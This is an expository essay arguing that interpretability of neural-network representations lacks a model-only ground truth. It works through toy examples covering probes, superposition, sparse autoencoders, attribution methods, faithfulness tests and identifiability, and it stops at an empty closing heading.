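# Why the interpretability of learned representations has no ground truth: to whom, for what purpose, at what level of analysis

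## What a learned representation is and what interpreting one involves

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The designers choose the procedure but not what the network learns, and reading the weights tells them very little about it. Interpretability research tries to find out what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of it concerns learned representations, which are the numbers that a trained network computes internally for each input and uses in its later steps. Researchers often call one representation interpretable and another not, but it is unclear what would make such a statement true, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against.

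### From an input to an activation vector

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. An activation vector is the list at one place in the network for one input. It changes with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes activations as the network's temporary states, in contrast to the more permanent weights that hold what it has learned.

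Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow this pattern with one twist. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to the vectors already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

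where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from other tokens. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, and the individual numbers inside it are what people usually mean by the model's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running sum as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Whatever a late layer "knows" about the input has to reach it through these vectors.

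The vocabulary is easier to define with a much smaller network. Suppose a network sorts photographs of balls into two bins, and one of its layers computes just two numbers for each photograph. The first number increases with the ball's redness and the second with its size. A small red ball gives (0.9, 0.2) and a large blue one gives (0.1, 0.8). The next layer doubles the first number, subtracts the second, and sends the ball to the left-hand bin if the result exceeds 0.5. The red ball scores 1.6 and goes left, while the blue ball scores −0.6 and goes right.

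### Features, concepts, probes and interventions

A feature is a candidate unit of a representation. In the ball-sorting network, the obvious candidates are the two numbers themselves, but a feature could also be a direction, which is a fixed weighting of the numbers (equal parts of each, for example). A concept is a category or property that a particular reader already knows and can name, such as "red" or "large". Interpreting a representation consists largely of making and checking claims that link features to concepts, such as the claim that the first number means "red".

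Usage in the literature is looser than this. Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information as a concept, including units for which people have no word. "Feature" has been harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully happy with any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered before its users have, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. The third, which they chose as a working definition while admitting it is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The second definition makes every feature interpretable by stipulation,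 whereas the third doesn't depend on human understanding, so whether anyone can understand a given feature is a separate question.

Researchers have two basic tools for tying features to concepts. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from activation vectors. To build one for the ball-sorter, a researcher labels a few hundred photographs "red" or "not red", records the activation vector at one layer for each, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If it also predicts the labels of new photographs, that layer's activations contain information about redness.

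A probe can detect information in a representation even if the network doesn't use it. If the next layer ignored the second number, a probe for size would work just as well, though size would not affect where any ball went. The second tool, intervention, tests for use by changing an input or an internal value and observing what follows. Changing the blue ball's first number from 0.1 to 0.9 raises its score from −0.6 to 1.0 and moves the ball to a different bin, so the network does use that number.

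Both tools work on real models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' experiment on a model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board state, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. The same overview cautions that a model may not robustly use the information that can be decoded from it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a controlled effect from an intervention supports a causal claim about the edit itself, but that explaining what the model does without the edit takes further evidence.

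### Superposition, and the move from neurons to directions

In the ball-sorter each number carries one property, but this is rarely true of real networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that is active for both cat faces and car fronts, and another in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. These neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make it hard to understand a network by studying one neuron at a time.

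The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: a network stores more features than it has neurons, by letting features share them. This sounds impossible, and a cut-down version of the ball-sorter shows why it isn't. Give the network a single number. Let a red ball add 1 to it and a large ball subtract 1, and suppose that each property is rare, turning up independently in a fraction $p$ of photographs. A reading of +1 then means red, −1 means large, and 0 means neither. The code fails only when a ball is both red and large, since the contributions cancel and the ball looks like neither. That happens with probability $p^2$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through this arrangement and find that a decoder which looks at the positive and negative parts separately recovers a share

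$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of the variation in each property. With $p$ at one in a hundred, that is 99 per cent. The best decoder that only multiplies the number by a constant and adds another gets 50 per cent, however rare the properties are. So a simple linear probe can score badly on a concept that is almost perfectly recoverable by other means, and a low probe score does not prove that the information is absent.

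Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such codes on its own. Since nobody has a list of the true features of real data, they generated artificial data with five known features, ranked by importance, and trained a small network to compress them into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Longer vectors can hold far more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of entries in the vector.

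If large models do the same, each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron mixes many features. Researchers then need to look for the direction, or particular weighting of neurons, that picks out a feature, rather than for a single neuron. This reasoning led much of the field to study directions instead of neurons.

The superposition hypothesis is now in dispute. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons, which originally motivated it, are weak evidence for it because they can arise without superposition. Rotating the coordinates of a code whose features do not overlap also produces them. Bricken and colleagues showed that training can favour them too, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The prediction error is about 0.8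 nats if the neuron is active for one feature and about 0.7 if it is active for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) and Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) argued that neurons were a better unit of analysis than most researchers had assumed.

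### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that a researcher trains on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ says how strongly that direction is present in $x$. The encoder computes this strength as

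$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

that is, a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. A dictionary entry together with its activation on each input is a latent (many papers simply say "feature"). The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers, as the superposition hypothesis would require. An SAE will train perfectly well whether or not the hypothesis is true.

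Training adjusts the weights of the SAE to lower a loss. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, is smaller when the SAE rebuilds the original vector more accurately. The second, the sparsity penalty, is smaller when the SAE uses fewer latents for each input and activates them more weakly. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

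Neither term depends on who will read the latents. In the ball-sorter example, a ball that is both fully red and fully large has the vector (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction of length 1 for colour and another for size reconstructs this vector exactly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dictionary also has a direction of length 1 along the diagonal, that latent can reconstruct the vector by itself, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower with one latent for "large red ball" than with separate latents for the two properties that a person would more naturally name, even if no person has any use for the combination.

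Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", by which they mean features that people can interpret and that explain the model's behaviour. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which roughly 65 per cent never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. These figures all describe the dictionary's fit and economy. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries on a layer with 512 neurons. They looked for a single number by which to judge whether their method was working, as error on fresh data is used elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

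Interpretation starts after training, when someone looks at the inputs that most activate a latent and proposes a description, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary useful if (1) people can say when each latent is active, (2) they can say what changing it does downstream, and the two accounts agree, and (3) the latents together explain a good part of what the layer does. The third criterion can be measured, but the first two depend on somebody's ability to give a description.

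### Two senses of "representation"

The word "representation" has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means whatever the model computes at some stage, so the ball-sorter's two numbers are a representation even if nobody ever finds out what they track. Philosophers of science more often mean something that stands for a thing in the world, as a map stands for a town. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) calls the first sense functional and the second relational, and argues that confusing them leads people to see more meaning in a network's parts than the evidence supports.

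The weakest requirement for a representation is that it correlate with what it represents. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that by this standard any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Harding, a philosopher, proposed a stricter standard in 2023. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases it as three conditions: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions provide evidence about the second. The third is contested, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that it isn't needed for identifying representations.

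Misrepresentation matters because it requires a fact about what the number was supposed to track. A white ball photographed under a red lamp gives a first number of 0.9. The network may have wrongly represented the ball as red, or the number may have stood for reddish light all along, in which case there was no error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it. One family of answers appeals to the function a state has acquired through its history, or to what later parts of the system do with it. But the ball-sorter's next layer doubles the number whether it stands for "red ball" or "red light", so inspecting that layer doesn't settle which it represents.

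*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a language model's activations carry information about whether a sentence is coherent, and that this information predicts the model's own verdicts. Its author still does not conclude that the model represents impossibility, because the signal may track some broader sense that a sentence resists ordinary reading. In March 2023, before there were large dictionaries of latents, Duede concluded that trained networks do represent their targets, but only as highly idealised models do, and that there is no good reason to think individual units stand for individual things. A latent that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs has since made the case for some individual units much stronger, but not for the millions of latents that nobody has examined.

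### What "interpretable" leaves open

Whether a representation is interpretable depends on who is reading it, for what purpose, and at what level of analysis. Most people would call the ball-sorter's two numbers interpretable, largely because the example assumes a reader who already has the words "red" and "large". A paint chemist who needs to tell scarlet from crimson might find the first number useless. Predicting which bin a ball will land in, changing the bin, and finding out how the network chooses a bin are also different tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a parallel point about language models, where a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or contribute to the model's own classification of it, and each claim needs its own test. The same network can also be accurately described as "it sorts by colour and size", as "it doubles the first number and subtracts the second", or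 by a printout of its weights, and someone may understand one of these descriptions but not the others.

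## Why an explanation has a test that a representation lacks

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the model $f = 3a + b$, where $a$ is an applicant's card debt, $b$ is their student debt, and a higher score means a riskier loan. An applicant with $a = b = 1$ scores 4. Someone explains the score by saying that the student debt contributed more than the card debt. We can check this by setting one input at a time to 0, its value for a person without that kind of debt, and running the model again. The score falls to 1 without the card debt but only to 3 without the student debt, so the explanation is wrong, even if everybody at the bank finds it convincing.

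Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a tiny neural network that computes the same score in two steps. Two hidden units compute $u = a + b$ and $v = 2a$, and the output is $u + v$. A researcher can record $u$ for any applicant, or raise it from 2 to 5 for this applicant and watch the score go from 4 to 7. Such runs fully describe what $u$ does, but none of them shows whether $u$ is interpretable. A loan officer would recognise $u$ as total debt. If a hospital used the same network with a patient's shoe size as $a$ and white-cell count as $b$, $u$ would be a sum that nobody has a name for, although the weights and the effect of every edit would be the same.

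The argument behind this contrast has four premises:

1. A check compares a claim with something measured independently of that claim.
2. An explanation of a prediction is a claim about the model's behaviour, which anyone with access to the model can measure.
3. "Interpretable" describes a relation between a representation and a reader.
4. No measurement of the model alone fixes that relation.

If all four hold, no single criterion settles whether a representation is interpretable. But each of the four has drawn objections, some of them good.

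### Independence, faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. People often conflate the two when they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

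They hold that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one. Comparing the explanation with human labels doesn't help either. Suppose a classifier flags a hateful message, and an explanation highlights the same words that annotators marked as hateful. The match shows that the explanation fits how people would do the task, but the classifier may have relied on something else, such as the punctuation.

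Even when an explanation improves users' decisions, that is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

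This standard is awkward for representations because it excludes the reader's opinion, and the reader is the obvious person to ask whether $u$ means anything. Researchers can instead test what readers can do. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, and the researcher scores their predictions against the actual output. Interpretability can therefore be tested independently, but a test of this kind measures the reader and the representation together, so another reader may get a different score.

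### What deletion tests depend on

The check on the bank's formula is a deletion test, also called an erasure test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two standard measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when a researcher removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how well those inputs alone preserve the output.

Both measures depend on what replaces a removed input. Setting card debt to 0 compares the applicant with someone who has none. Suppose the average applicant has a card debt of 0.9 and no student debt, and the bank replaces each input with its average. Removing the card debt now lowers the score from 4 to 3.7, while removing the student debt lowers it to 3, so the student debt ranks higher. Both tests are valid, but they use different baselines, so an explanation that ranks the two debts is incomplete unless it includes the baseline.

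With a language model, it is less clear what "absent" should mean for a word. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual replacements, such as vectors of zeros or random tokens, are unlike anything the model saw in training. A change in output may then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the word. They therefore call an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds models to meet these conditions. Its Steerling-8B was trained to reconstruct text with some tokens masked, so a masked token is familiar input. A researcher who studies a model trained only on intact text still has to choose a replacement and justify it.

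### Saliency maps and attribution scores

Some popular methods of explanation fail simple tests. A saliency map marks the pixels that a method scores as important for an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that describes what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. For a linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights must give a new explanation.

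Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the weights changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, and its relative Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted the parts of the image that a viewer would expect. People had found these maps persuasive, but the maps from the two methods that failed depended little on what the network had learned.

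*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. The map of an untrained network may highlight it, and so may a correct map of a trained one, in which case their similarity doesn't show that the method is flawed. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its Guided Backpropagation maps then differed clearly from those of an untrained network. They also pasted together pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of each pair determine the label. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the right photograph. Yona and Greenfeld knew which maps were correct because they had designed the tasks, and they stress that in general nobody knows this. A randomisation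 test can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a weak test, and a method that passes it may still produce incorrect maps.

The most general negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that give each input a score and have two properties. One is completeness: the scores $\phi_j$ for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline distribution $\mu$,

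$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The other property is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Let model A be $f(z) = z$, and let model B rise as $3z$ until $z = 0.5$ and then fall as $2 - z$. Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so both get a score of 1. But when the input goes from 1 to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9. Someone who takes a positive score to mean that a larger input gives a larger output is right about A and wrong about B, and can't tell from the score which model they have.

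Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any class of models rich enough to bend in this way, which includes ordinary neural networks. Consider any rule that looks only at the scores and answers a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near $x$. Let its sensitivity be the worst-case chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity the worst-case chance of answering no when the truth is no. Then

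$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a person who ignores the model and tosses a coin does equally well. Linear models such as $3a + b$ escape the theorem. A slightly richer family, $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, already causes trouble: under the conditions that Bilodeau and colleagues set, the score has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases.

They also tested ten trained networks for each dataset. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varied one input slightly across the copies, and ran the network on all of them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

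The experiment could reveal these methods' failures only because their answers could be checked against the networks' behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Their theorem counts against a family of summaries, but behaviour can still be measured.

### When several explanations pass

A more serious difficulty is that different explanations can pass the same test. Suppose an alarm rings if either of two sensors fires, and both have fired. The alarm still rings if we keep only one sensor's signal, whichever one we keep. Each sensor was therefore enough to ring it, and a test of sufficiency gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Deleting the signals one at a time also leaves the alarm ringing, so neither sensor seems to matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways in language models have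 the same effect, so a feature the model uses may seem dispensable when a researcher removes it.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much this kind of freedom matters in practice. The study searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. The behaviour, a standard test case, was working out which of two named people a sentence should end with. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

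Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 per cent of the total, was that the behaviour occurs mainly in the model's early layers. The second most common, with 28 per cent, was that it occurs mainly in the late layers. Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27 per cent of pairs still gave different statements, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough for two competent analysts to be confident of reaching the same account. These results come from one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether larger models behave similarly.

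Researchers haven't agreed on how to grade an explanation as a whole, either. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* attributes this to a general lack of ground truth. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen surveys and found eleven usable criteria, but no threshold at which an explanation becomes good enough. In the experiments in *The Price of Freedom*, minor changes to the settings caused large swings in evaluation results, and without correct answers it is hard to say which settings are right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

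Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs than ask whether it is faithful at all. Later studies, reviewed in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), found that the faithfulness of importance scores varies with the task and the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can still advance science if their limits are stated and they lead to hypotheses that experiments can test.

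The second premise therefore holds for some claims but not others. Running the model gives the right answer to "What would the score be without the card debt?" The question "Which debt is the reason for the score?" has a right answer only after someone has specified the comparison. An explanation has a ground truth to the extent that its claims answer questions like the first.

### Could interpretability belong to the representation alone?

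Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that a representation is understandable only to the extent that its reader can understand it. Their example is the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need to follow a diagnosis but which may be gibberish to the patient. They then build a mathematical model of the reader.

Defining interpretability as something a computer can calculate from the representation, such as sparsity, removes the reader from the definition but can favour representations a reader would not want. In the ball-sorter, the sparsity penalty favoured a single latent for "large red ball" where a person would want two. Marconato and colleagues call the relationship between sparsity and interpretability unclear, and point to networks that were designed around supposedly interpretable concepts but learned to respond to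 parts of an image with no obvious meaning.

Another candidate is the length of the shortest description of each unit, but this depends on vocabulary. The hidden unit $u$ has a two-word description for anyone who knows the phrase "total debt", and a pathologist can say "intraepithelial" where most other people would need a sentence. Mathematicians can make length more objective by measuring the shortest computer program that computes what the unit computes, because changing the programming language then alters the length by at most a fixed constant. For descriptions of a few words, though, that constant can be larger than the description.

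The best evidence for an objective measure comes from vision. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared image models and found that the strongest predictor of how interpretable people found a model was locality, the extent to which its features respond to confined parts of an image. Benchmark performance did not predict interpretability. Locality is easy to compute and could save researchers a lot of work, but they learned that it mattered only by asking people, and they would have to ask again for a new kind of model or reader. The study also suggests that people's confidence is an unreliable guide, since raters were most confident about a model called DINOv2, which was among the least interpretable on two of the study's measures.

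Defining "interpretable" as "sparse" or "local" would give the word a ground truth. It would not answer whether people can understand the network, which is the question that most people who use such definitions started with.

Steerling-8B computes its score for each possible next word by adding contributions from named concepts and a remainder, so the effect of removing a concept's contribution follows by arithmetic. Madsen and colleagues still list the accuracy of the names as a further condition. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the label misleads even though the arithmetic is exact. A researcher could discover this by trying the variable on texts about men's and women's sport, because "sports" already has a meaning for readers, which the researcher can compare with what the variable does.

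### What the weights leave out

A fact about a network could be missing from its weights, even though the weights and an input together determine every activation and output.

The more complete an account of a network is, the harder it is to read. The weights are an exact account, "this network recognises cats" is a readable one, and anything useful lies in between. If one method indicates that the network relies on ears and whiskers and another indicates that it relies on eyes and tails, experiments on the network can show which is more accurate, but not how much accuracy a reader should give up for a shorter account.

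*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) contains a formal version of the problem. It defines an interpretation of a circuit as a simplified causal model whose outputs match the circuit's to within a chosen error. By this definition every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, which the paper concedes is not very useful. The paper also describes interpretations as human-understandable, but the formal definition omits that requirement and so cannot exclude the circuit itself. Interpretations are not unique either, because they depend on which variables the researcher chooses for the simplified model.

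None of this makes explanations arbitrary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the realist view that networks have explanations researchers can extract, as opposed to stories that merely fit the behaviour. The bank's network adds the two debts, so an account on which it multiplies them is false. One can accept this and still hold that whether someone can follow the true account is a separate fact, which also depends on that person.

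Learning facts about the mechanism also requires suitable experiments. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares a magnetised iron filing with an unmagnetised one, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, texts in which sentiment and topic always change together cannot show which of the two a unit tracks. Since interpretability has no list of true concept labels, the paper suggests asking what a representation allows an interpreter to do, given the experiments available.

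Interpretability researchers have also debated online what a ground truth would look like. One answer is that interpreting numbers always means interpreting them *as* something, such as a representation of a car or a search procedure inside the network. The ground truth would then be a correct definition of that thing, exact enough to compare with the numbers. Small networks that learn to add on a clock face are a favourable case because they build their answers out of waves called Fourier components, which mathematicians have already defined exactly.

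This is a good account of why toy problems are easier, and researchers do lack definitions of the required kind for almost all everyday concepts. But even a perfect definition of "represents a car" would only settle whether a unit represents a car. It would not help a reader who had never heard of cars. This hardly matters for cars, but it matters for "intraepithelial", and even more for features that no existing word describes.

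The four premises imply that measuring the model alone cannot settle whether a representation is interpretable. A criterion may well exist once someone has specified the reader and the task. People's verdicts needn't differ much either, because people share many concepts and different networks may tend to learn the same features.

### Four claims behind one word

Some of the disagreement comes from using "interpretable" for several different achievements. In their survey of 138 studies of SAEs, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that a researcher might be making:

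- **Recovery of a known structure.** The SAE has found features that were really there. Researchers can check this directly only where they know the structure already, usually because they generated the data themselves.
- **Meaningful description.** A description in words predicts when a feature is active or what it does. A few well-chosen examples are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from new examples that include near misses, and from descriptions that distinguish the feature from similar ones.
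- **Faithful mechanism.** The explanation identifies computations that the original model uses. This takes controlled interventions and a search for other routes by which the model could have produced the same result.
- **Usefulness.** The feature helps with a stated task, in a fair comparison with other methods and with side effects counted.

Success at one doesn't imply success at another. In the hospital's version of $u$, the description "shoe size plus white-cell count" predicts the unit's value perfectly, so it passes any test of prediction, but no doctor would say that the number means anything to them. Lamsiyah and colleagues made meaning testable by asking for accurate predictions, but a description can give those without corresponding to any concept its reader has.

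Researchers can just as easily mistake usefulness for mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a network with three numbers can reproduce. One layer holds $p$ and $q$, a third number $r$ bypasses that layer, and the network outputs "yes" if $r + 3q$ is positive. On ordinary inputs, $q$ is always 0, while $p$ and $r$ are both 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". So $r$ determines the output on these inputs, and the network never uses $p$.

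A researcher who doesn't know this suspects that the direction (1, 1) in the layer carries the answer. To test this, they take a "yes" input, with $(p, q) = (1, 0)$, and replace its component along that direction with the component from a "no" input, $(-1, 0)$. The result is $(0, -1)$. The output becomes $1 - 3 = -2$, so the network answers "no". The edit works every time, and the direction correlates perfectly with the answer on ordinary inputs. But the edit moves a signal from $p$, which the network ignores, into $q$, which is inactive on ordinary inputs. The researcher can therefore change the answer reliably but is still wrong about how the network arrives at it.

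## Many coordinate systems and many labels fit the same activations

The ball-sorting network describes each ball by its redness $r$ and its size $s$, but another pair of numbers would serve equally well. Let

$$u = \frac{r+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-r}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The small red ball, with $(r, s) = (0.9, 0.2)$, now has the coordinates (0.78, −0.49), and the large blue ball, with (0.1, 0.8), has (0.64, 0.49). The next layer used to compute $2r - s$. If it computes $(u - 3v)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the two balls again score 1.6 and −0.6. Every other ball keeps its score too, because the second formula is just the first one rewritten.

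Most people would call $r$ "redness", but $v$, which is high for balls that are large but not red, has no everyday name. Both versions of the network make identical predictions, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the numbers that people can name. An analyst can also leave the weights alone and describe the original layer just as accurately in terms of $u$ and $v$.

The rewritten network would no longer match the original if the layer set negative numbers to zero before passing them on, because the layer would then treat $r$ and $s$ differently from mixtures of the two. This gives some reason to treat the neurons inside an MLP as natural units. There is much less reason to treat the coordinates of the running sum that connects a transformer's layers this way, because every part of the model reads the sum through a weight matrix, and a suitable change to those matrices cancels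 any rotation (leaving aside the rescaling steps).

### When the data can pick the axes

Perhaps the photographs favour one pair of axes even though the predictions don't. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so somebody who sees only the tosses cannot distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

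The same thing can happen to the ball-sorter's axes. Suppose redness and size are independent Gaussian variables (they follow bell curves), each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(r, s) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(r^2 + s^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1 as well. However many photographs a researcher collects, they will fit both descriptions equally well.

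With other distributions, an analyst can tell the two coordinate systems apart. Let redness and size each independently be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the balls sit at the four corners of a square. After the rotation, $u$ and $v$ can each be $\sqrt{2}$, 0 or $-\sqrt{2}$, but $v$ must be 0 whenever $u$ is not. They are uncorrelated but not independent, so an analyst who requires independent coordinates can reject them.

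Independent component analysis, or ICA, exploits this difference. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that it works for any number of factors with smooth densities, and with two factors the core of the proof takes one line. Suppose a rotation by an angle $\theta$ also gave independent variables $x_1$ and $x_2$. The logarithm of their joint density would then be a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, so its mixed second derivative would be zero:

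$$\sin\theta \cos\theta \,\big[\ell_1''(r) - \ell_2''(s)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } r, s,$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log densities of redness and size. Either $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the axes or flips their signs, or both second derivatives equal the same constant. Only Gaussians with equal variance satisfy the second condition. ICA can therefore recover the factors, apart from their order, sign and scale.

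### Non-linear mixing brings the ambiguity back

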